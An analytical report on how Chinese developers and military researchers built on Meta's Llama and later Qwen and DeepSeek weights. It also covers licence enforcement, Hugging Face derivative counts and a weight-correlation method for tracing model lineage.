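Yi-34B was far ahead in Chinese and behind on reasoning and code. 01.AI attributes the weaknesses to its choice to include little mathematical or programming text in the pretraining data, because it expected to add those skills later. The company ran many of these tests itself and acknowledges that scores vary with the wording of the questions. Even so, two models of nearly the same design had quite different strengths, as one would expect if data explains most of the difference between models.

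### What 01.AI gained from Llama anyway

01.AI writes that it experimented extensively with other designs but ended up changing little in the LLaMA architecture. Its report lists three changes. Both model sizes use grouped-query attention, which Llama 2 has only in its largest size. 01.AI also changed one setting of the rotary embeddings to handle longer texts. The third change is the width of the SwiGLU step, but LLaMA already used the same ratio (the source of the 10,923 in the formula). Llama's own code has settings for the other two, so the Hugging Face post could fairly call the architecture the same.

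Yi gained more after training, from software other people had written for Llama. 01.AI had chosen 34 billion parameters so that a compressed version would fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. Owners of these cards needed programs to compress and run the model, and volunteers had written many of them for Llama. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion pointed to a program that could run Yi after an edit to handle the two names. Another wrote that conforming to Llama's names would bring the model more fine-tuned versions and wider use. A user named chargoddard soon published a conforming copy, *Yi-34B-Llama*, which loads in standard Llama code. Users of the original had to run code supplied by 01.AI, which cautious users avoid, while the copy needed this only for its tokenizer.

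01.AI has since credited the Llama community with reducing the work of building a model from scratch. EleutherAI agrees that a developer who ignores Llama's architecture and naming is at a disadvantage. But these benefits do not require new weights from Meta. If Meta had stopped after the first LLaMA, 01.AI would have had the same published ideas and a slightly older version of the same code, and it would still have had to pay for all of its pretraining. If programmers had then moved to another format, 01.AI would have lost users and free tools.

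### Which Chinese models started from Llama's weights

Other Chinese developers started from Meta's weights. Cui and colleagues trained the original 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter LLaMA models further on Chinese text. They used at most 48 Nvidia A40 processors at a time, whereas pretraining runs may take months on thousands of processors, according to 01.AI's report.

*Ziya2* describes a much heavier adaptation by IDEA, a Chinese research institute. Its researchers considered pretraining from scratch extremely expensive, so they instead continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 700 billion tokens, roughly a third as many as Meta had used. Nearly all of this data was ordinary Chinese and English text and code. A second stage added question-and-answer tasks, and a short third stage added rewritten mathematics problems. To keep the model from forgetting what it had learned,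 they mixed text from the first stage into the later ones.

Ziya2 scored 10% higher than Llama 2 on MMLU, 68% higher on C-Eval and 138% higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers considered Llama 2 good at general English tests but poor at Chinese, mathematics and programming. Most of Ziya2's general knowledge in English seems to have come from Llama 2's weights, and most of its Chinese and mathematical ability from the institute's own training.

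Chinese developers were also building large models before Llama. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 released between 2020 and 2022. Huawei and its partners produced PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, within a year of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3. Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the start-up Zhipu AI released GLM-130B in August 2022. The GLM family began in March 2021, nearly two years before Meta announced LLaMA.

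Many of these models were large but were trained on little text. The PanGu team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, and Alibaba cut the training of its model PLUG from a planned 120 days to 35. Ding and Xiao take both as signs that the developers were short of computing power. LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as PanGu-α, and had at most 65 billion parameters. That probably explains why its weights appealed to Chinese teams without large computing budgets, even though the country's biggest laboratories could already train larger networks.

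| Model | Starting weights | Relation to Llama's design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B (August 2022) | Not Llama's, which came out later | None, for the same reason | Ding and Xiao |
| Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca (April 2023) | LLaMA, 7 to 33 billion parameters | Same, with a larger vocabulary | Cui and colleagues |
| Yi-6B and Yi-34B (November 2023) | Random, by 01.AI's account | Nearly the same | *Yi* |
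| Ziya2 (November 2023) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Same, with a larger vocabulary and numerical fixes | *Ziya2* |
| Baichuan and Qwen (2023) | Unclear from the design alone | Same general design | *Yi* |

The last row needs some care. 01.AI's report places Baichuan and Alibaba's Qwen in the same line of design as LLaMA, but Yi shows that a shared design doesn't reveal which weights a model started from. Size is weak evidence that Qwen did not start from Llama's weights. The Qwen model in 01.AI's comparison has 14 billion parameters, a size Meta never released for Llama, and further pretraining alone would change a model's size only slightly, if at all, through the vocabulary. Alibaba had also been pretraining large models since 2021. Baichuan 2 comes in sizes of 7 and 13 billion, the same as Llama 2, so its size doesn't show whether it started from Llama's weights.

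### The presentation to Premier Li Qiang

On 13 March 2024, three weeks after the New York Times article, Premier Li Qiang visited BAAI, and state television broadcast some of the slides he saw there. The South China Morning Post reported that, according to the slides, most domestic models were built on Llama, which showed "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". They also stated that dozens of domestic chip designs, each with its own software, made training models with 100 billion parameters "very unstable".

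The television report did not say who wrote the warning. *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) attributes it to BAAI's researchers, but the South China Morning Post reports only that the slides carried Zhipu AI's logo and that Zhipu confirmed it had been present. If Zhipu wrote the slides, it was describing its competitors. BAAI and Zhipu had developed GLM-130B together, and Zhipu told the newspaper that it had already built a model in the 100-billion-parameter class. Both BAAI and Zhipu had something to gain from persuading the premier that independent Chinese models were rare and needed support. This doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to ask what "built on" meant.

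If the phrase refers to architecture and software conventions, the table supports it. Every 2023 model in the table has Llama's general design, but so did many American and European models, and by then such a design was close to an industry standard. It would be odd to call this a lack of self-sufficiency, because the design's parts came from open research by Google and Chinese groups, among others.

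If the phrase refers to weights, the table shows real dependence, but only for some models. The Chinese LLaMA series and Ziya2 started from Meta's weights, while GLM-130B did not and, by 01.AI's account, neither did Yi. Five entries are too few to test a claim about "most" of a market. The newspaper counted more than 200 Chinese models at the time. The government had approved just over 40, along with applications built on them. A majority may well have been fine-tuned Llamas, because fine-tuning costs so little that a small company can produce a "new" model in days. But a count of models treats each of these the same as a model that took months to pretrain. Even if the slides were right about the number, that would not show that China's strongest developers needed Llama.

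Journalists also blurred the two meanings. In November 2023 the South China Morning Post called Yi-34B a model built on Meta's Llama system. The same article quoted Hartford's view that models may share an architecture and have completely different training data. Mendoza's article wrongly describes Llama as something developers used to train services such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models.

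### How 01.AI stopped pretraining

01.AI kept pretraining for most of 2024, and *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits both a pretraining team and a post-training team. But in mid-December 2024, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, the company told its pretraining and infrastructure staff that it was reassigning them. By the end of the month, Alibaba's model division had made offers to members of the pretraining team, and Alibaba's cloud business had absorbed the infrastructure team. Lee denied rumours that he had sold the teams and presented the move as a joint laboratory, in which Alibaba would train the very large models and 01.AI would make smaller ones for industry. He said that only the technology giants could still bear the cost of training at that scale. 01.AI had earned a little over 100 million yuan, about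 $14 million, in 2024.

In that interview, on 7 January 2025, Lee still expected to train models up to the size of Yi-Lightning. The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* reports that demand for DeepSeek's models surged among Chinese chief executives in late January, and that 01.AI abandoned its own models and came to rely entirely on DeepSeek's. On 17 March, 01.AI launched WanZhi, a platform that installs and customises DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models for companies, according to Zhang (2025). Lee argued that pretraining makes financial sense only for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and he named Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance. TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025) reports his forecast that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the three major developers left in China.

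The forecast was too narrow, since Moonshot and Zhipu have kept releasing large models, but Lee has kept to his decision. In 2026 The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* described his company as having about 240 people and no longer building foundation models. It fine-tunes DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and the GLM models of Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and combines them with software that organises a client's data. About half of its business is outside China, and it plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027.

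The developers who had started from Llama's weights did not have to change course in this way, because they had never relied on their own pretraining. Cui's team, for example, moved on to Llama 2 and then to Mixtral.

01.AI would lose much more now than in 2023 if other developers stopped publishing their weights. In 2023 it could train its own base model, and Llama mainly saved it some design work and brought it users. Its products are now fine-tuned versions of other companies' models, and the people who trained Yi have gone to Alibaba or elsewhere. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, 01.AI could switch to Qwen or GLM, which it already uses. If all three developers stopped, it would have to rebuild a team that it gave up partly because good weights were free.

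## Chinese military research that fine-tuned Llama

Chinese military researchers, like 01.AI today, can switch base models fairly easily because developers that only fine-tune have little invested in any one model. In 2024, several groups of these researchers published work that used Meta's Llama models, and in 2025, units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) were asking suppliers for DeepSeek by name.

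### ChatBIT

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, by Pomfret and Pang of Reuters, drew attention to the early work on 1 November 2024. It described ChatBIT, a military chatbot that six researchers had presented that June in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of the six, including the lead author Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The paper lists a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

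*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is about open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and is unrelated to open-source software. The researchers argue that language models invent facts too often for military analysts to rely on them. To address this, they collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Meta model on them. Such fine-tuning is cheap, since LMSYS, a group of mostly American university researchers, reported in its announcement *Vicuna* (2023) that fine-tuning a model of that size on 70,000 conversations cost about $300.

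Zhang's team tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, the model that LMSYS made this way. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, describes two of the test questions. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a detailed account of its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. Asked how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to its combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave the fuller explanation. Both questions could be answered from a good reference book. According to Cheung, the researchers nonetheless considered ChatBIT ready for military question-answering and analysis. They also wanted to explore "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making" after further refinement. They did not say whether anyone was using ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm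 what it could do.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used for most models. That is a poor comparison because those trillions are used in pretraining, which Meta had already done. Vicuna needed fewer records for fine-tuning than ChatBIT. Pineau also asked what the researchers had achieved, which was a fair question because their test could not show much.

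### What the 90% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a reference answer. They used two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE, the second in three versions. One version, ROUGE-N, is the share of the reference answer's N-word sequences that also occur in the model's answer:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{matching } N\text{-word sequences}}{\text{all } N\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

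If the reference answer is "The laboratory is based in Adelphi, Maryland", a model that answers "The laboratory is based in Austin, Texas" matches five of the seven words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 71%. The correct answer "Its headquarters are in Adelphi, Maryland" matches only three words and scores 43%. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that ChatBIT invents fewer facts, which was the team's goal.

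ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 3.2 points on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2, 1.6 on ROUGE-L (which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order) and 2.4 on BLEU. These margins are narrow if the scores run from 0 to 100, as they usually do. Some gain was to be expected, because fine-tuning on military dialogues teaches a model the field's usual phrasing whether or not its answers become more accurate.

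The number that made headlines was a different one, 90%. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4". In the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model*, ChatBIT itself performed at about 90% of GPT-4's level. Cheung's account shows that the figure describes Vicuna, but Cheung also gives GPT-4 as the model it was compared with. LMSYS had compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, which then normally ran on the older GPT-3.5, and had used GPT-4 only as the judge.

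For that comparison, LMSYS had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna averaged 8.0 and ChatGPT 8.7, so Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The scoring was lenient enough that LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to hold a conversation, averaged 6.4 in its own comparison with Vicuna. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not good at judging code and mathematics. The 90% therefore describes a different chatbot, Vicuna, measured against ChatGPT, a weaker system than GPT-4.

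### Which Llama it was

Accounts also differ on the base model. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2 13B, as does Acen (2025) in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a commentary for a Singapore research institute. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* quotes a differently worded version of the Reuters story, which has "an earlier Llama 13B".

The base model was almost certainly the first LLaMA. The paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B in both its Chinese and English versions, though a little doubt remains because people sometimes use the name LLaMA for both generations. Pomfret and Pang date the base model's release to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA; Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung describes the model as based on Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the first LLaMA and gives the amount of training text as one trillion tokens,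 half of what Meta used for Llama 2.

ChatBIT matters for the question of withdrawal because Meta had intended the first LLaMA only for users it approved, a much tighter restriction than it placed on Llama 2, yet researchers at the Academy of Military Science still obtained the weights. The ChatBIT team may have applied for access through one of its universities or found a leaked copy.

### Jamming, war games and police work

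Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of air combat in which a plane jams enemy radar to protect itself. Llama 2 chose the general jamming settings, and a program trained by reinforcement learning made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31%. These scores measure success by the simulator's own rules, so the gain is evidence that the training method worked in the simulator, but it does not show how the system would perform against a real radar.

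Researchers at an institute of Norinco, the state-owned arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to control "computer-generated forces", the simulated troops in a training exercise, to make them react more realistically to terrain and threats. Outside the military, a June 2024 paper on "intelligence policing" proposed using Llama to summarise reports, classify incidents and help police decide which calls to answer first. Cheung names Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, as one place where such methods were under study.

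Cheung concludes that these adaptations are improving China's defence capabilities. The papers don't support so strong a conclusion. The AVIC and Norinco projects were simulations or designs for simulations, and ChatBIT was a chatbot that narrowly outperformed another. Cheung also relays Chinese researchers' complaints that Llama was trained on general text with little military content and too little Chinese for it to learn the finer points of the language.

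### Why Meta's licence did not prevent it

Meta's terms prohibit using its models for military purposes, warfare, espionage and weapons development. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. In the fuller version of the story in the Taipei Times (2024), a Meta spokesperson said "the alleged role of a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States in AI.

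The spokesperson was right that the model was old, because Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July and Llama 3.2 in September. The word "single" is harder to defend, because AVIC and Norinco researchers had used Llama 2. The model's age is also a weaker defence than it sounds, since a team that can fine-tune an old Llama can fine-tune a new one, and Meta was still releasing a better base model every few months.

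Meta was badly placed to enforce Llama's licence, which would have required it to learn of a breach, sue, and win an order that the other side had to obey. It could not monitor downloaded copies, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that Meta has little control over models on servers in other countries. The ChatBIT paper had been public for months when Reuters asked Meta about it. An American court's judgment would carry no force inside a Chinese military academy, a Chinese court would be unlikely to rule against one, and neither court could retrieve the files. The researchers evidently saw no risk, since they named Llama in journals that anyone can read.

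The same terms did constrain users within reach of American law. Later that November, according to Acen, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence work. American contractors had needed that change, while Chinese researchers had gone ahead without permission.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

Chinese military developers were already using Chinese weights when Reuters published its story. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found patent applications from 2024 that name both foreign and Chinese models. In *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one of the Chinese GLM models to pick out names, relationships and events from public sources, a task close to ChatBIT's. Most of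 them were at an institute of the state missile maker CASIC. The best evidence for 2025 comes from tenders, which are notices inviting suppliers to bid. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

| Date | Organisation | Models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Academy of Military Science and two universities | LLaMA | Military questions and answers | Zhang and colleagues |
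| August 2024 | Norinco | Llama 2 | Simulated troops | Cheung |
| October 2024 | AVIC | Llama 2 | Radar jamming | Cheung |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2, Code Llama | Processing satellite images | Haver |
| October 2024 | Norinco | ChatGLM | Every stage of intelligence work | Haver |
| December 2024 | CASIC | GLM | Extracting facts from public sources | Zhao and colleagues |
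| December 2024 | Academy of Military Science | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Chinese news briefs from English websites | Haver |
| 2025 | PLA units | DeepSeek (12 tenders), Qwen (1) | Various | Taipei Times |

Norinco appears twice, with an American model in August and a Chinese one in October. In December 2024, six months after the ChatBIT paper, its co-author Geng Guotong was behind the Academy of Military Science's patent application, which lists Llama as one of five model families that could serve as the base.

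However, a patent application that names a model is weak evidence that the applicant used it. In September 2024, another institute of the academy filed an application that mentions Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models whose weights Google DeepMind never released.

DeepSeek's models spread quickly after the company became famous in early 2025. Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted them within months. In February, Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can autonomously carry out combat-support tasks at 50 kilometres an hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* also treats the model's success as a political achievement, under the Chinese slogan of "algorithmic sovereignty", which means less dependence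 on Western technology.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have done the widest search so far, reading thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from the past three years. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, described some of them in April 2026. One unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent penetration". Another request involved "psychological attack" and propaganda. These uses go well beyond the general-knowledge questions that ChatBIT's developers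 put to it.

Fine-tuning may also matter less as base models improve. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues describe a simulation of cooperating aircraft by Zhejiang University and AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu. Their system gives a general-purpose model a text description of the situation and turns its reply into orders. They relied on carefully written prompts and tried both GPT and DeepSeek models, so a developer using this method can replace the model without repeating any training.

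Chinese weights probably replaced Llama in new purchases in 2025, but a broader shift is harder to establish because the evidence for the two periods is of different kinds. The Llama cases come mostly from research papers, and researchers can use any model they can download. The DeepSeek cases come largely from procurement notices. Many of these require domestic technology, according to McFaul and Bresnick, so buyers had a reason to avoid naming an American product. A year-by-year count of the models used in Chinese military research papers would be a fairer comparison, but no one has published one.

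Some Llama weights may also have stayed in use under another name. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 processors for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's best-known models have 671 billion parameters, but its 70-billion-parameter model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. If the laboratory meant this model, it planned to use a version of Llama.

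### Whether the army used these models, and whether it needed Llama

A published paper is good evidence that somebody built a prototype. A tender goes further by showing that a unit is ready to spend money on a system, but it doesn't show that the system arrived or worked. The PLA asked for bomb-disposal robot dogs in November 2024, and IBTimes UK reports that it is unclear whether anyone filled the order. The closest Haver comes to proof of use is a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence, and Haver warns that sellers of such systems have an incentive to exaggerate. McFaul and Bresnick also write that their documents don't allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

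Deployed systems could also be better than the published ones, because an army is unlikely to describe its best intelligence system in a journal. Outsiders can't tell from these sources how large any gap is.

The public record suggests that the work did not need Llama. The best sign is that the CASIC team chose GLM for a similar task. In 2024 a Chinese team could also choose Qwen, Baichuan or Yi, and all of these models, like ChatGLM, had been trained on far more Chinese text than LLaMA. Yi-34B, which was far better in Chinese than the largest Llama 2, had come out seven months before the ChatBIT paper. It was larger than ChatBIT, which has 13 billion parameters, but there were Chinese models of that size too, such as Baichuan 2. Zhang's team may have picked LLaMA because it was familiar, or because Vicuna was also built on it, which made the two models easier to compare.

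The case is less clear for work begun in early 2023, when there were fewer Chinese models and most were weaker. Llama may have saved some groups several months of waiting, but that advantage had largely gone by the time Reuters reported on the work. The PLA also began turning to DeepSeek before Meta released its last Llama model in April 2025, so a shortage of American weights cannot have caused the change.

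McFaul and Bresnick argue that China still depends on American technology to train its own models. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers trained many of their models on American-designed chips, and reportedly also on the output of American models. The PLA benefits whether or not these companies mean to help it. A State Department spokesperson has accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military, but a military unit can download DeepSeek's published weights without asking the company, just as the ChatBIT team did not need Meta's consent. If American developers stopped publishing weights, Chinese laboratories could still buy or rent American chips where the rules allow it.

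## Counts and weight tests of derivative models on Hugging Face

Reuters and CSET found the Chinese army's uses of open models in individual papers and tenders. Researchers can count many more adapted models on Hugging Face, because many people who adapt an open model publish the result there and name the model they started from.

### How the hub records a model's parent

Each model on Hugging Face has a documentation page, the model card, on which the uploader can declare a base model. The site uses these declarations to list the fine-tuned versions of each model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) points out that the declaration is optional and unverified. Even honest uploaders can make the record wrong by leaving the field empty, entering the wrong model or reposting somebody else's file.

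A model's declared descendants include fine-tuned models, merged models and many quantized copies, which hold the same weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantizing a model takes little computing and no further training, and volunteers often publish one model at several precisions, each of which can count as a separate derivative.

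The number of derivatives is a poor measure of how much work followers put in. Ziya2, which IDEA made from Llama 2 through heavy continued pretraining, can add one to Llama's total, the same as a volunteer's 4-bit copy. Even chargoddard's renamed copy of Yi-34B can count as a descendant of Yi. The counts also omit followers who keep their weights private. Cursor, for example, sells access to Composer 2, so it has no need to upload the weights.

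### What the censuses counted

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had better data than most researchers because their team included Hugging Face employees and could use the site's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models and 97.6% of all downloads. They also paid four trained annotators to trace the origins of the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 models in all.

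The annotators called a model derived if it inherits another model's weights before further training, quantization or merging. Shared architecture or code was not enough. The annotators had to rely on model cards, code repositories and papers, so they could miss a derived model if its developer did not disclose the base model.

Weighted by downloads, 21% of the models in this sample were made from another model by supervised fine-tuning, 16% by continued pretraining and 4% by quantization. Reuse of weights is clearly common, but these figures aren't specific to language models. The sample includes models that recognise images, transcribe speech or classify text, and models that generate text had only about a fifth of the downloads in 2025.

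The mix of derivatives has also changed. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3%. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of the downloads of recent models. A growing share of the activity recorded on the hub is therefore distribution of existing models, which helps users but adds nothing to a follower's ability to train.

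Automated downloads also inflate raw download counts. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small old model called OPT-125M whenever its automated tests run, although hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. To exclude such traffic, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. By that count, models from Chinese organisations received 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and models from American organisations received 15.8%.

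Both shares look small because unaffiliated users had 33.8% and international or online groups 23.8%. Many of their uploads are copies of models from large companies. For example, the ten most downloaded new models of that year included compressed versions of a small Qwen and a small Llama. The researchers credited such downloads to the original developer in their charts of market share over time. But the 17.1% and 15.8% are based on who uploaded the file, so they understate how much people used Chinese and American models.

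*China wins the open model race*, The Decoder's report on the same study, put China at 44.2% of downloads and the United States at 27.9%, a lead of about sixteen percentage points, compared with about one in the paper. The article attributes 2.7 billion downloads to China alone, more than the paper's total of 2.2 billion, so its figures cannot come from the filtered logs. They probably come from the study's public dashboard, which uses less precise data.

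Hugging Face published a newer count on 14 August 2026, and the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes its main figures. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Llama. Google's models had 82,506. The ratios imply about 58,000 derivatives for Meta, including about 32,000 for Llama. Qwen's family gained 180 to 210 repositories a day during the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 40,000 in total, so more than a quarter of its derivatives were less than eight months old.

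The report lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning, many of them made from Qwen. Its ranking suggests that Hugging Face credits some models to an intermediate copy and not to the original developer. If so, a model fine-tuned from Unsloth's copy of Qwen counts toward Unsloth's total, and the figure of 151,448 understates how many models descend from Qwen. That figure also includes an unknown number of copies that involved no training, so it overstates how many followers built something new.

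Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, compares this number with the 151,448 on "Hugging Face alone", so Alibaba may be including models from other sites, such as its own platform ModelScope. Alibaba has an interest in the larger figure, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a count on Hugging Face.

### From Llama to Qwen

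By several measures, Chinese open models overtook American ones around the middle of 2025. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Qwen had the most derivatives by then. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open models, found that total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August, and that the gap had grown to more than 400 million by the following March. A Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder found that Qwen replaced Llama as the most downloaded family of language models in September. That month, 63% of newly uploaded fine-tuned models were built on Chinese models.

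The last of these figures is the most useful for judging followers, because it leaves out downloads and old models and shows what people chose when starting a project that month. The totals change more slowly, since every Llama derivative from 2023 stays in the count. Even so, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Qwen's total had passed 100,000 by March 2026.

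Hugging Face attributes Qwen's success to Alibaba's frequent updates and its steady addition of sizes and tasks, which let developers reuse the family in many settings. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar point to Global Times, saying that American developers offer far fewer choices outside the middle sizes. Download data fit this explanation. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, although the average was 20.8 billion, so a leading developer with only one very large model would serve few of these users.

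Some developers who left Llama moved to non-Chinese models. By August 2026, Google's models had more derivatives than Meta's, and Fortune reports 418 million downloads of Google's models in 2026, compared with 227 million for Meta's. A follower who wanted to avoid Chinese models could still choose an American family more popular than Llama.

Switching to a new base model costs little for lightly modified models. A LoRA adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a follower who changes base has to train a new one, but can reuse the training examples. Retraining a model like Vicuna on a new base would cost a few hundred dollars. IDEA would have had to repeat its continued pretraining to move Ziya2 to another base, unless the new base already had the Chinese and mathematical skills the institute wanted, as many did by 2025.

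Qwen had the most derivatives only months after Meta's last Llama release. Such a lead takes a long time to build, so many followers must have been choosing Qwen while Meta was still publishing. The hub data is therefore good evidence that followers move when they find something better, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a leader withdraws and nothing comparable is available.

The counts are also of repositories, not people. Qwen could have gained its lead from developers who had never used Llama, including many in China who wanted a model that was good in Chinese from the start. A study that followed the same accounts from year to year would show how many switched from Llama to Qwen.

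### Reading lineage from the weights

Fine-tuning changes each weight only a little, so comparing the files can reveal a derivative's connection to its parent even if the uploader declares nothing. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) proposes a simple measure for this, called Trace.

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values, written $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$ and so on. Trace summarises the matrix in one number, its spectral energy:

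$$t(W) = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2}$$

A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has an energy of 5. Squaring every number in the matrix, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the same result, so a computer can find the energy quickly without calculating the singular values.

Trace calculates this energy for the same kind of matrix in every layer, giving a profile that rises and falls from the first layer to the last. To compare models of different depth, it stretches the shorter profile to the length of the longer one by filling in values along straight lines between the known points. Suppose a four-layer base model and its fine-tuned version are compared with an unrelated three-layer model whose energies are 6, 9 and 12. The three-layer profile would be stretched to 6, 8, 10 and 12.

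| Layer | Base model | Fine-tuned version | Unrelated model, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.1 | 12 |

The score is the correlation between two profiles, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to rise where the other falls. With $a$ and $b$ as the energies of the two models in each layer, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ as their averages:

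$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar a)(b - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar a)^2 \times \sum (b - \bar b)^2}}$$

The base model's average is 6.5, so its layers differ from the average by −1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The unrelated model's average is 9, and its differences are −3, −1, 1 and 3. This gives

$$r = \frac{4.5 - 0.5 + 1.5 - 1.5}{\sqrt{5 \times 20}} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

The same calculation for the base model and its fine-tuned version gives 0.998. The real method repeats it for all seven kinds of matrix in a layer and averages the results. Correlation doesn't depend on overall size, so doubling all of a model's weights doesn't change its score.

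Chen and colleagues say their test covers more than 110 pairs of models. They list 57 pairs, and doubled that number by adding a little random noise to a copy of each model. The 27 pairs in which the two models have different developers all come from the same eight models.

| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Average Trace score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 27 | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
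| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Same base model | 20 | above 0.99 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Pairs of models with the same base score near 1, and the test separates them perfectly from all other pairs, as two earlier methods also did. Below that level the ranges overlap, so a score of 0.5 could come from two unrelated models or from two sizes of one family. A random pair from the same family scores higher than a random unrelated pair 85% of the time, which is better than earlier methods. But models of different sizes in a family don't normally start from each other's weights, so only the scores near 1 matter for tracing who built on whom.

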